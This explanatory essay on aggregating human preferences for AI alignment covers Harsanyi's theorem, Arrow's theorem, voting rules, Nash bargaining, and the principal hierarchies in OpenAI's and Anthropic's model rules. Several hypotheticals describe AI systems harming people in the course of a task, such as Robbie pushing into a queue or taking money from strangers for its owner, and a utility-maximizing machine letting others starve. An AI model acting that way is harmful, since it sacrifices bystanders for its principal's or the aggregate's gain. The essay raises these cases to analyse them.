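Suppose a robot, Robbie, is shopping for its owner, Harriet, and there are ten people ahead in the queue, each of whom takes a minute to serve. If Robbie goes straight to the front, Harriet gets her shopping ten minutes sooner and the ten others each wait one minute longer. If a minute matters equally to all of them, her gain equals their combined loss. Robbie will therefore push in if it gives Harriet's preferences even 1 per cent more weight than other people's.

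Robbie will stay at home only if it gives Harriet's preferences far more weight than that. If an evening of its help is worth 1 unit to Harriet and 100 to someone in a disaster area, her preferences must count for more than 100 times as much as a stranger's. But with a weight of 101, Robbie would also take £100 from a stranger to get Harriet £1, if a pound was worth the same to both of them. A weight high enough to make Robbie worth buying would therefore make it unsafe for everyone else.

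A reader who commented on Hanson's review suggested giving harm more weight than help. Robbie could count each unit a stranger gains as 1/200 of a unit and each unit a stranger loses as 2. It would then stay with Harriet, because the stranger's gain of 100 units would count as only half a unit. It would also wait its turn, because the other shoppers' ten lost minutes would count as 20. Another commenter objected that penalizing harm to people amounts to putting a large weight on helping them, but that is true only if a loss and a missed gain count equally, and the reader proposed counting them differently.

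This looks like the best way out of the dilemma, and it resembles ordinary morality, which asks more of people when they might harm someone than when they could help. But Robbie needs a baseline for measuring gains and losses. Evicting a tenant clearly takes something away. Refusing Sam the flat may only deny him a gain, or it may take away a fair chance he was entitled to. His preferences would count 400 times as much on the second view as on the first.

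Hanson also objects that Russell seems to imagine Harriet as the only person with an advanced robot. If nearly everyone has one, other people's robots will watch for cheating and work together to discourage it. Hanson therefore expects no more trouble from clever robot servants than from clever human ones.

Hanson's answer is persuasive for queues, where everyone present can see the offence and has a reason to object to it. It could also work in the housing market. If thousands of applicants had AI assistants, the assistants could compare refusals and discover that an agency was rejecting people unlawfully. But the agencies' systems might be more capable than the applicants', or might cooperate with one another. And when a harmful act is legal, the robots need an agreed rule to enforce. Hanson's answer also doesn't help those who cannot have a robot on their side, such as animals and future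 people.

### Malice and envy

Baum asks whether designers should exclude people such as serial killers, as some democracies bar convicted criminals from voting, and warns that ideas about who is mad or dangerous have changed greatly over time. Designers could also give a person standing but ignore some of their preferences.

Harsanyi took this second approach. In a 1977 essay on morality and rational behaviour, he defended adding up people's preferences but left out those that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He argued that utilitarians care about other people's preferences out of goodwill, and that nobody has to help one person maliciously hurt another out of goodwill towards the first. He still considered malicious people members of the moral community, but did not count their hostile preferences.

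Few people would defend counting sadism, but envy is far more common. In *Human Compatible*, Russell uses some simple algebra to show that the two can have the same effect. Let a be Alice's wellbeing and b be Bob's. Suppose she cares about his wellbeing by an amount c, and about being better off than him by an amount p, which covers both pride and envy. Her utility is then

a + cb + p(a − b) = (1 + p)a + (c − p)b

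If p is larger than c, Alice's utility falls whenever Bob's wellbeing rises, as a sadist's would. Suppose c is 0.1 and p is 0.3, and Bob has six neighbours who all feel as Alice does. A machine could give Bob 1 unit of wellbeing without reducing anyone else's. Each neighbour's utility would fall by 0.2, for a total of 1.2, so a machine that added up everyone's utilities would withhold the benefit. If it ignored pride and envy but kept the neighbours' concern for Bob, it would value the benefit at 1.6.

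This is a good reason for Russell's proposal to give such preferences no weight, but they are hard to recognise. A landlord who turns down a family may dislike people of their nationality or may be worried about noise. A tenant who objects to a neighbour's lower rent may be envious or may think the landlord is treating tenants unfairly. A machine that sees only what people choose would have to guess their motives, and if it guessed wrong, it could dismiss a legitimate complaint as envy.

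### Preferences shaped by oppression

People can also come to want less because they have learned that asking for more is useless or dangerous. Suppose a landlord evicted a tenant for complaining about damp. Her next flat is damp too, but she says nothing, and a system that learns from her behaviour infers that she doesn't mind. Philosophers use the term "adaptive preferences" for wants that people have adjusted to bad circumstances.

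Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in *Position* that an AI that learned preferences formed under corrupt institutions would strengthen those institutions. Their examples include *wasta*, the use of personal connections to get jobs and services in parts of the Middle East. In the World Values Survey, about nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said that getting a job this way was common. Fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that taking a bribe at work was never justifiable. Kazeev and Phan call these attitudes rational adaptations to corrupt institutions rather than defects of character.

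The bribery figure is better evidence of what people accept than the *wasta* figure, because someone who says that connections are common may hate having to use them. In that case, the mistake would be to infer approval from behaviour, and the person's preference would not need correcting.

Discounting an adaptive preference is harder to justify than discounting malice. Ignoring a sadist's wishes protects the victim, but ignoring the tenant's apparent indifference to damp overrules the person the machine is meant to help, who may have decided that other things matter more to her. The machine could instead ask her what she would want if complaining carried no risk. An honest answer would still be her own preference, but she might be too frightened to give one.

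### A fixed floor

Kazeev and Phan want to set limits that nobody's preferences can change. They propose that an AI should aim for competence, meaning it should solve the user's actual problem, but only in ways that are accurate, honest and lawful. It could adapt to local customs, such as forms of address, and to reasonable disagreements, such as whether to put the individual or the family first, but not to values that break the limits, however many people held them.

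Kazeev and Phan argue that AI companies publicly reject many popular values. They cite UNICEF figures according to which about 30 per cent of adults worldwide believe that raising a child properly requires physical punishment. They also estimate that well over two billion adults live in countries where most people reject homosexuality. A chatbot that reflected local opinion would have to go along with such views in many places. Its designers could prevent this only by overruling the majority there, so Kazeev and Phan think the designers should do so openly.

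Critics could object that majorities have a better claim than researchers or companies to decide what the floor contains. Kazeev and Phan reply that a majority can endorse unjust rules, and that the people who label training data are not a democratic majority anyway. They want developers to publish each version of the floor with their reasons, so that others can challenge it.

They also consider the objection that their floor is just a set of modern Western values. They accept that their defence of it comes from a particular tradition, but say that each part can be judged by something other than popularity. Facts determine whether a statement is accurate, results determine whether advice is competent, and an AI is honest if it does not assert what it internally represents as false. They use "lawfulness" mainly to mean that rules apply predictably to everyone.

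This is a reasonable answer for accuracy and honesty, but these standards rule out less than Kazeev and Phan suggest. They count more than 130 jurisdictions where hitting children at home is legal. An accurate chatbot would have to tell a parent that hitting harms children, but a parent who cared only about obedience might still want advice on how to do it. Refusing that parent requires a further judgement that the child's wellbeing counts.

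The letting agency's system could likewise be accurate, honest, lawful and very good at finding tenants who pay on time, yet give no weight to what applicants want. Kazeev and Phan say that the user's goal determines what counts as competence, and that developers should keep separate safety limits on requests that are lawful but harmful. Developers would have to decide whose harm matters when setting those limits, and the floor does not specify this.

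### How OpenAI and Anthropic rank the parties

AI companies decide whose preferences count when they write down how their models should behave. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their own applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and the developer. The developers are usually business customers that build products on OpenAI's model.

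Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, explains that the revision left this chain of command essentially unchanged. Rules at the highest level, called root, can come only from the Spec itself. Users can explicitly override user-level rules. The lowest level consists of guidelines, which are weak defaults that the model can drop when the context suggests it should. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, most of the rules are defaults that developers or users can change, and OpenAI says its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

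People who are neither developers nor users have no place in the chain of command, but they have some protection. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* listed preventing serious harm to "users or others" among the company's goals, along with protecting OpenAI itself from legal and reputational harm. Under the 2026 revision, the model should act with care, which includes attending to the circumstances of those affected.

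Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI moved the rule about controlling and communicating side effects from root level to user level, where a user can override it. This may have weakened this protection, since side effects often fall on people outside the conversation. But the change may make little practical difference, because users could already authorise many side effects under the old version.

*Our approach to the Model Spec*, published in March 2026, says that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's own goal and not one for its models to pursue autonomously. Russell's first principle, by contrast, makes satisfying human preferences the machine's only objective. According to the revised Spec, as Mowshowitz quotes it, a model "undermines human agency" if it privately decides what someone really wants or what future society should choose.

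If the letting agency built its screening system on OpenAI's model, the agency would be the developer, its employee would be the user, and Sam would be neither. But if he applied by talking to the agency's chatbot, he would become a user, and the model would follow his instructions unless they conflicted with the agency's or OpenAI's. His place in the chain of command depends on whether he talks to the system himself, although he has just as much at stake either way.

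Anthropic also distinguishes between following people's instructions and considering their interests. Its constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, names three kinds of principal: Anthropic itself, operators (the businesses and developers that build products on Claude) and users. Claude should generally trust them in that order, but the order is not strict. An operator can restrict what Claude does for users, but cannot turn Claude against their basic interests. Claude should also consider third parties' interests, without taking instructions from them.

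Under these rules, the agency could tell a Claude chatbot to discuss only lettings with Sam, but could not have it deceive him in ways that damage his interests. If Claude screened his application without talking to him, he would be a third party. Claude would have to judge how much his need for the flat should count against the agency's wish for a reliable tenant, because the constitution has no formula for weighing them. Mowshowitz describes this as a broader difference between the companies, with OpenAI relying more on rules of action and Anthropic putting more emphasis on Claude's character and virtue.

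## Adding preferences up, and the objections to it

Anthropic's constitution has no formula for weighing one person's interests against another's. But a theorem published in 1955 by the economist John Harsanyi implies that a machine which weighs them consistently will act as if it had one, and that the formula is a weighted sum. Harsanyi wanted to leave malicious preferences out of the sum.

### Harsanyi's theorem

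The theorem has four premises. Each person's preferences obey the axioms of expected utility theory. The machine's preferences obey them too. Everyone, including the machine, agrees on how likely each outcome is. The machine respects unanimity: if everyone likes one lottery at least as much as another, so does the machine, and if at least one person also likes it more, the machine does too.

In *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) list four axioms. Completeness means that for any two lotteries, either one is better or they are equally good. Transitivity rules out cycles, such as A being better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. Independence means that mixing the same chance of a third outcome into two lotteries doesn't change which is better. Continuity means that a small enough chance of any outcome, however good or bad, can be offset.

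If the premises hold, the machine's utility for any option x is

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

where U₁ is the first person's utility, and w₁ is a positive weight that stays the same whatever the options are.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk prove a simple case in which Ann and Bob each get a piece of fruit. Both like bananas most and coconuts least, so for each of them a banana has a utility of 1 and a coconut 0. Suppose an apple has a utility of 0.6 for Ann and a strawberry 0.8 for Bob. The machine assigns a utility of 1 to both having bananas and 0 to both having coconuts. Suppose it assigns 0.5 to one having a banana and the other a coconut. If Bob always gets a coconut, only Ann's fruit can vary, so unanimity requires the machine to follow her preferences. An apple for Ann and a coconut for Bob is therefore worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. By the same reasoning, a coconut for Ann and a strawberry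 for Bob is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

The machine could toss a coin in two ways. In the first toss, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob the strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. In the second, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob the strawberry. Either way, Ann has a 50 per cent chance of an apple and Bob has a 50 per cent chance of a strawberry. Neither of them prefers one toss to the other, so the machine must value the tosses equally. The second toss is worth 0.35, the average of 0.3 and 0.4, so the first must be too. In the first toss, tails is worth 0 because both get coconuts. Heads, which gives Ann the apple and Bob the strawberry, must therefore be worth 0.7, or 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8.

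*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes that Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, which later writers repaired. His 1955 version also used a weaker form of unanimity, which required only that the machine be indifferent whenever everyone else was. This allows negative weights, so a machine could satisfy every premise while working against Bob.

### Where the weights come from

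The theorem does not determine how much weight each person's utility gets. The 0.5 for each person in the fruit example was an assumption. A machine that gave Ann's utility a weight of 0.9 and Bob's 0.1 would also satisfy the premises, as would a robot that gave its owner a million times the weight of anyone else. The theorem therefore can't determine how loyal Russell's robot should be to Harriet. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, accepts that Harsanyi's result supports weighted utilitarianism at most.

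Harsanyi had a separate argument for equal weights. He asked what a rational person would choose for a society if they had an equal chance of being anyone in it, with that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. Such a person would maximise the average of everyone's utilities. In the town where 60 residents would each gain 1 unit from a festival and 40 would each gain 2 from quiet, this person would choose quiet, because its average gain is 0.8 and the festival's is 0.6.

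This is a good account of impartiality. It gives less guidance to a company whose customers are paying for a product that favours them, because the company never set out to be impartial. It also assumes that the quiet-lovers' 2 really is twice the festival-goers' 1.

### Comparing one person's utility with another's

Dev and Elif share an office. Opening the window is worth 3 units to Dev and 0 to Elif, and keeping it shut is worth 2 to Elif and 0 to Dev. A machine that adds these up will open the window. If we double all of Elif's numbers, it will keep the window shut, by 4 to 3. But doubling them doesn't change her choices, even between lotteries, because it doubles the expected utility of every lottery she might face. Observing her choices therefore can't show which set of numbers is right.

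We can't tell how strongly a person feels from her mistakes, because the Bradley–Terry model makes the same predictions if her utilities double and her reliability, b, halves. Engineers who fix b at 1 for everybody assume that people who choose equally consistently feel equally strongly.

A common solution is to use a rule that puts everyone's preferences on the same scale, but the choice of rule can change the result. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) describes a way to average the weights that stakeholders give to features of an outcome. The method first scales each person's weights so that their squares add up to 1, though the paper notes that the weights themselves could be scaled to add up to 1 instead.

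Suppose one stakeholder cares only about a patient's chances of survival, while another gives equal weight to survival and time spent waiting. If each stakeholder's weights are scaled so that their squares add up to 1, the average counts survival about 2.4 times as much as waiting. If the weights themselves add up to 1, the average counts survival 3 times as much. Now suppose two patients need the same heart, and one is ahead by 1 unit on survival while the other is ahead by 2.7 units on waiting. The heart goes to the patient who has waited longer under the first scaling, and to the patient more likely to survive under the second.

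Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, look for a unit that people already share. Money would be one if an extra pound always raised each person's utility by the same amount, whatever else they had. But people can share more than one unit. Dev might be willing to give up either £30 or one hour of free time to have the window open, and Elif £10 or two hours to keep it shut. In pounds, opening it wins by 30 to 10, but in hours, keeping it shut wins by 2 to 1. Caradonna and Raines conclude that choosing between such units takes further economic or moral judgement.

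Harsanyi (2008) thought that philosophers and economists had exaggerated the problem of comparing different people's satisfaction. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, he gives the example of someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert who wonders which friend would enjoy it most. People's tastes differ because of their genes, education and experience. If the same psychological laws connect these causes to satisfaction in everyone, there is a fact about which friend would enjoy the concert most, even if the giver guesses wrong. Harsanyi admitted that he might never know whether admirers of a very esoteric kind of abstract art enjoyed it or were deceiving themselves, but he thought few important decisions depended on such cases.

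He also warned that mistakes are most likely when comparing people from very different cultural and social backgrounds. A chatbot with users in every country has to make many more of those comparisons than someone giving away a ticket.

Ng's *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* also defends comparing people's happiness. Following the economist Francis Edgeworth, it measures happiness in units of the smallest increase a person can notice. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that if these units are equal for everyone, a more sensitive person gains more from the same pay rise.

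Even a shared unit of utility might measure the wrong thing. Suppose one option gives two people 5 units of wellbeing each, and another gives one person 10 and the other none. Total wellbeing is the same, but total utility may differ. Lotteries measure utility by the risks people will take, and for a cautious person each extra unit of wellbeing may add less utility than the one before. If utility is the square root of wellbeing, the equal split has a total utility of about 4.5 and the unequal one about 3.2. Amartya Sen therefore objected that Harsanyi had shown how to add up utilities, not wellbeing. Greaves replies that "wellbeing" had no exact numerical meaning before decision theory supplied one, so the dispute is largely about words. Designers still have to choose a measure, and their choice can determine which option ranks higher.

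### Options that a person cannot rank

Nadia has two job offers, one near her ageing father and one abroad that she has wanted for years. She can't say which is better. The employer near her father then offers an extra £500 a year. That would settle the matter if the two jobs were exactly equal, but she still can't decide.

No utility function can describe her preferences. She prefers the local job with the extra £500 to the same job without it, so the function must give the improved offer a higher number. If the job abroad gets a number at least as high as the improved offer's, she should prefer going abroad to the original offer. If it gets a lower number, she should prefer the improved offer to going abroad. But she has neither preference. An AI system that asks her to choose between the two jobs will still record a choice, and a reward model fitted to that choice will treat it as a preference.

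*Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) discusses work by economists who have extended Harsanyi's approach to people like Nadia by giving each person several utility functions. One of Nadia's functions might reflect her concern for family and another her concern for her career. She prefers an option only if all her functions rank it higher. Suppose the family function gives staying 1 and leaving 0, and the career function gives the reverse. If her brother would gain 2 units from her staying, and the machine counts both people equally, staying wins by 3 to 0 using her family function and by 2 to 1 using her career function. If her brother would gain only half a unit, staying wins using the family function but leaving wins using the career function, so the machine can't rank the two options. Adding up preferences can therefore still work when people's preferences have some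 gaps, but it no longer ranks every pair of options.

### Equality and fair chances

The unanimity premise rules out valuing equality for its own sake. In one coin toss, Ann and Bob either both get a fruit they like or both get coconuts. The other toss guarantees that one of them does well and the other badly. Someone who cares about equality might prefer the first toss, although neither Ann nor Bob does. Greaves considers this a principled reason to doubt that a machine should always follow unanimous preferences between lotteries.

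The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to applying the independence axiom to society's preferences. Suppose a hospital has one dose of a medicine and two equally ill patients. If saving either is worth the same, a machine that obeys the axioms will rate tossing a coin no higher than always choosing the patient whose name comes first in the alphabet. Most people would think the coin fairer. A defender of the axioms can answer that losing without a fair chance is a worse outcome than losing a toss, and that the machine should score it lower. This makes preferring the coin consistent with the axioms, but the machine then needs a measure of how much unfairness matters.

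### Utility monsters and the separateness of persons

Even if all the premises held, adding up preferences could lead to conclusions that many people reject. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined "utility monsters", who gain far more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. Suppose a machine has 100 meals to share among ten people. Nine of them gain 4 units of benefit from each of their first ten meals and nothing from any after that. The tenth person, the monster, gains 5 units from every meal, however many they eat. Sharing the meals equally produces 410 units, and giving them all to the monster produces 500. A machine that maximized the total would therefore let the other nine people starve.

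Unlike a utility monster, real people value a first meal much more than a hundredth, so adding up utilities usually favours sharing. Designers could also limit any monster's influence by scaling everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1. But this would also limit the influence of a person in agony, whose need for a painkiller really is greater than other people's need for anything on offer.

John Rawls made a broader objection in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), that utilitarianism ignores the fact that people are separate. Someone who visits the dentist accepts pain now to avoid more pain later, and the same person suffers and benefits. A machine that adds up utilities makes this kind of trade between different people. Suppose a delivery company's system can send its lorries out at night. Ten thousand customers would get their parcels slightly sooner, a gain of 0.01 units each, and a woman who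 lives beside the depot would lose 50 units' worth of sleep. The customers' total gain of 100 units exceeds her loss, so the system sends the lorries, even though no customer gains anything close to what she loses.

Harsanyi's argument for equal weights provides a reply. Someone with an equal chance of being any of these 10,001 people would accept the night deliveries, because a tiny risk of losing 50 is worth taking for a nearly certain gain of 0.01. People accept similar risks whenever they drive to the shops for something they could do without. This reply is strong when nobody knows in advance who will lose, but it is weaker here because the woman by the depot was always going to lose.

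### Arrow's theorem

If comparing strengths of preference is so difficult, a machine might use only people's rankings. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this has a serious limit. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, set out his conditions for a rule that turns individual rankings into a social one:

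- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- The social ranking covers every pair of options and has no cycles.
- If everyone prefers A to B, society ranks A above B.
- How society ranks A and B depends only on how each person ranks A and B. This is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences always become society's, whatever anyone else wants.

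With three or more options, no rule meets all these conditions. The Borda count, for instance, violates independence, which is why removing an answer nobody would choose could change the winner in an earlier example.

Rankings show who prefers A to B, but not how strongly. Independence stops the rule from looking for clues in how people rank other options. The rule is left with a list of who is on each side, and verdicts based on such lists can form a cycle, as they did when three housemates voted on pizza toppings. Utilities add the missing information. Here are some that fit the housemates' rankings:

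| | Onion | Pineapple | Mushroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Cleo | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 7 | 3 |

Ranking the toppings by their totals can't produce a cycle, because the totals are numbers. Taking mushroom off the menu leaves the other totals unchanged. A topping that everyone prefers to another gets the higher total, and nobody is a dictator.

This doesn't contradict Arrow's theorem, because the sum uses how strongly people care as well as how they rank the options. If Ben cared a fifth as much about pizza, his ranking would be the same, but onion would beat pineapple by 4 to 3. The theorem covers only rules that would give the same result in both cases.

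This escape from Arrow's result depends on comparing utilities between people. If Ben's numbers had no common unit with Ana's, his 5 and his 1 could describe the same feelings on different scales, and a rule would have to treat them alike. Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's result still holds in that case, even though the numbers show the relative strength of each person's own preferences. As *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) explains, Sen also showed that the limits change once a rule can use some comparisons between people. Caradonna and Raines prove that a planner who uses a shared unit and keeps the rest of Arrow's conditions must add up people's utilities.

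Scaling everyone's utilities from 0 to 1 gives them a common unit but violates independence, because removing one option can change how the others rank. With all three toppings available, pineapple scores 1.67, onion 1.5 and mushroom 1.2. Without mushroom, each housemate's favourite of the remaining two scores 1 and the other 0, so onion beats pineapple by 2 to 1.

Arrow thought that comparing utilities between people "has no meaning", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*. Anyone who agrees has to weaken one of the conditions.

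### Choosing a voting rule

Conitzer and colleagues, a group that includes Russell, recommend weakening independence. Many voting rules then become available, and they can disagree completely. In one of the group's examples, 23 people rank three options:

| Number of people | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

C wins under the Borda count. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and transfers its votes to each voter's next choice. A then beats B by 12 to 11. In head-to-head votes, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Ranked pairs drops the narrowest of these wins, A's over B, so B wins.

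Social choice theory, the study of such rules, can show each rule's faults but not which winner is right. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes how adding a near-duplicate of one option can change the winner. This fault matters especially for language models, which can produce endless paraphrases of the same answer. The three pizza toppings tie under the Borda count, but if the menu adds a second, almost identical mushroom pizza, pineapple wins, because it beats mushroom by two to one and that win now counts twice. The survey reports a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates, so that the two mushroom pizzas count as roughly one. Engineers still have to define how similar two answers must be to count as near-duplicates.

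The theory also bears on whom to ask and what to ask them. Conitzer and colleagues suggest choosing annotators the way some governments choose citizens' assemblies, so that a small panel reflects everyone the system affects. Halpern and colleagues describe research in which asking people for the best of three answers, or recording how long they take to decide, reveals more than a single choice between two. These methods could help a machine estimate how strongly people feel. But to compare Dev with Elif, it would still need assumptions about how each of them shows strength of feeling, since one may simply read more slowly.

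### Helping the worst-off first

Rawls proposed judging a society by how its worst-off members fare, rather than by the sum of everyone's utilities. Applied to utilities, this is the maximin rule, which chooses the option whose worst-off person has the highest utility. Harsanyi points out that maximin requires a different comparison between people. A machine using it must know whether Dev or Elif is worse off, whereas a machine adding up utilities must know whether Dev would gain more than Elif.

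The rule protects the nine hungry people from the utility monster. It also protects the woman by the depot if she is the worst-off person affected. But under this rule, a tiny gain for the worst-off outweighs any loss to everyone else. If one person has a utility of 10 and 999 others have 50, maximin requires raising that person to 11 even if all the others fall to 12.

Harsanyi argued in 1975 that nobody lives by the rule of judging a choice only by its worst possible outcome. In his example, someone in New York with a dull, badly paid job is offered a much better one in Chicago, but they would have to fly there, and the plane might crash. Under the rule, they would stay in New York.

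Some rules lie between the sum and maximin, such as multiplying people's utilities. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half of people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but the first answer has the higher product, since 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. Doubling one person's numbers would double every product and leave the winner unchanged, so this rule avoids the problem with Elif's units, but it needs a meaningful zero for each person.

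### Three objections to aggregate preferences as a target

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton argue that AI systems shouldn't aim to satisfy humanity's aggregate preferences, even if someone found a way to compare different people's preferences.

Their first objection is that the preferences engineers collect may not reflect what matters. Suppose developers ask users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that can reproduce copyrighted stories, and most say yes. The total may fairly measure immediate enjoyment, but it leaves out the writers and any legal or moral concerns the users have. A majority vote on which answers are harmful will also miss antisemitic tropes if most annotators fail to notice them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto, and that the people most exposed to a harm might have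 more say in identifying it, partly because they tend to know more about it.

This is a convincing objection to treating training data as a vote. A supporter of Harsanyi could accept it and still add up people's welfare, using better estimates that include the writers' losses. The paper distinguishes between the rule a system follows and the standard by which we judge the results. Giving copyright holders a veto might be the rule that produces the greatest total welfare.

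The second objection is that nobody could compute the best outcome. A single AI serving everyone would have to infer billions of people's preferences, coordinate production across the world and plan for an uncertain future. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compare this to central economic planning, and note that some problems of optimal planning under uncertainty have no general algorithm. Markets and other decentralised systems can need exponentially less computation. Again, the objection is strong against one machine that plans for the whole world, but weak against a hospital system comparing a dozen patients. Even an imperfect plan may be better than the available alternatives.

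Finally, the paper argues that no developer with a realistic chance of building an impartial machine has an incentive to do so. Companies have to raise money, satisfy customers and answer to their home governments. Russell similarly pointed out that nobody would buy a household robot that kept leaving to help strangers. A plan for AI therefore can't rely on companies adopting equal weights voluntarily, though this doesn't show that equal weights are morally wrong. An attempt to build an impartial machine would also concentrate enormous power, which its creators could use to impose their own values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather have many AI systems, each following standards that the people it affects could agree on.

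### Hidden weights and explicit ones

The best defence of adding preferences up is that shared decisions involve trade-offs whether or not anyone writes them down. A hospital with one donor heart and two suitable patients can treat only one of them. If it follows a doctor's intuition, or a model trained on past decisions, it still gives some weight to survival and some to waiting time, but nobody can see how much. Halpern and colleagues make the same criticism of ordinary reward models, which settle trade-offs between competing values but obscure how.

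If the hospital publishes a rule that counts survival three times as much as waiting, a patient can ask why it isn't twice as much. Doctors can check whether the rule disadvantages older people, and the hospital can change it. Explicit weights may look more scientific than they are, as the two ways of scaling the stakeholders' weights showed, so the hospital should also publish how it scaled them.

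However, a hospital can be open about how it makes decisions without adding up preferences. It could be equally open about always treating the sickest patient first, or about tossing a coin when two patients have similar claims. Even a patient who can see exactly how the hospital weighed their life against someone else's may reasonably ask who gave it the authority to make that comparison.

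## Negotiated preferences: bargains and standards people could accept

Agreement can justify a decision to the people who lose by it, without anyone first measuring their utilities on a common scale. For example, a patient who questions a hospital's authority to compare lives might accept it after learning that patients and doctors together agreed on the rule. But an AI system can't work out what people would agree to just from knowing what each of them wants.

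### From wanting to settling

Dev and Elif, who share an office, are still arguing about the window. An AI could not predict what they would settle for just from how much each of them cares, because that also depends on what happens if they fail to agree. Elif has little reason to give way if she can move to an equally good room down the corridor, but she may accept an open window in the mornings if she has nowhere else to go.

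It also depends on the reasons they give each other. If Elif explains that pollen makes her ill, Dev may decide that he no longer wants the window open. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a community divided over online speech. Some members value free speech because it helps people find the truth and govern themselves, while others want limits on harmful speech to protect people's dignity and safety. Each side can challenge the other's reasons, and they might find a rule that meets both concerns. A system that records only how each group ranks free speech and moderation leaves out these reasons and will treat the dispute as a difference of taste.

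People's wants can also change, or first take shape, during a discussion. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research on how this happens. People favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even if the odds are identical. They may express different preferences depending on whether researchers ask them to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. After choosing, they also tend to like what they picked more than before and what they turned down less, especially if their preferences were weak to begin with.

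This makes agreements harder to interpret. If Dev and Elif settle on opening the window in the mornings, that may have suited both all along, or the conversation may have changed what they wanted. A change is welcome if Dev has learned about the pollen, but not if a persuasive mediator has worn him down. Kanwal and Tran argue that designers should pay attention to how AI systems influence preferences and aim for changes that people endorse on reflection.

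### Nash bargaining

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash worked out how the prospect of no deal should affect an agreement between two rational people. For each possible agreement, we take the utility it gives each person and subtract what that person would have without a deal. The Nash bargaining solution is the agreement for which the product of the two gains is highest:

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

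Here u₁ and u₂ are the two people's utilities under the agreement, and d₁ and d₂ are their utilities if they fail to agree. The rule excludes any agreement that leaves either person worse off than no deal, because that person would refuse it.

Suppose two sisters, Mina and Rosa, are thinking of buying a household robot together. They have three possible timetables for sharing it:

| Timetable | Mina's utility | Rosa's utility | Sum | Product if no deal gives (0, 0) | Product if no deal gives (0, 4) |
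|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 11 | 1 | 12 | 11 | Rosa refuses |
| Y | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 5 |
| Z | 3 | 8 | 11 | 24 | 12 |

Timetable X has the highest total utility, while maximin selects Y, which gives the worse-off sister the most. If neither sister can afford a robot alone, the Nash solution is also Y. But if Rosa can buy herself a smaller robot worth 4 units to her, the Nash solution is Z. The sisters value the timetables as before, so a machine given only those values could not predict which one they would choose.

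Like any rule that multiplies utilities, this one requires a meaningful zero for each person but no common unit. Here the zero is each person's utility if they reach no deal.

Nash proved that only this rule meets all four of the following conditions. Neither person could do better without the other doing worse. Two people in identical positions gain equally. The units and zero points we use for each person's utility don't affect the outcome. Removing an agreement they would not have chosen doesn't change the one they choose.

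The proof allows people to agree on lotteries, which can help both sisters. A lottery with a 38 per cent chance of X and a 62 per cent chance of Z is worth about 6 to Mina and 5.3 to Rosa, so both prefer it to Y. If Rosa can buy her own robot, the solution has only a 10 per cent chance of X and is worth 3.8 to Mina and 7.3 to Rosa.

### Bargaining power

Mina gets a worse timetable because her sister has more money, not because of anything Mina did. Many people would object to an AI system that served them less well for that reason. A company or country that can manage without a deal has the same advantage over one that cannot.

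Rosa could also gain by making failure to agree worse for Mina. Suppose neither sister can afford a robot alone, but Rosa credibly threatens to do something that would leave Mina 1 unit worse off if they don't reach a deal. The product for Y is then 6 × 5 = 30 and the product for Z is 4 × 8 = 32, so Rosa gets Z, the timetable she likes best, without having to carry out the threat. The malicious 1 per cent in Yudkowsky's note on extrapolated volition could use the same kind of threat to demand the whole future.

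A bluff may work too. Critch (2017) points out in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that people have a reason to exaggerate how well they would do without a deal. If Mina believes that going without a deal is worth more than half a unit to Rosa, the solution moves from Y to Z.

Defenders of bargaining can reply that a shared system has to offer each party more than it could get alone, or the stronger one will leave. Critch's example is two countries deciding whether to share a very powerful AI system. If they can't agree on what it should do, they may race to build separate ones, with less time to make them safe. An unequal deal could be better for both countries than a race. This gives the weaker country a good reason to sign, but it doesn't make the terms fair, since people can have good reason to accept unfair terms when the alternative is worse.

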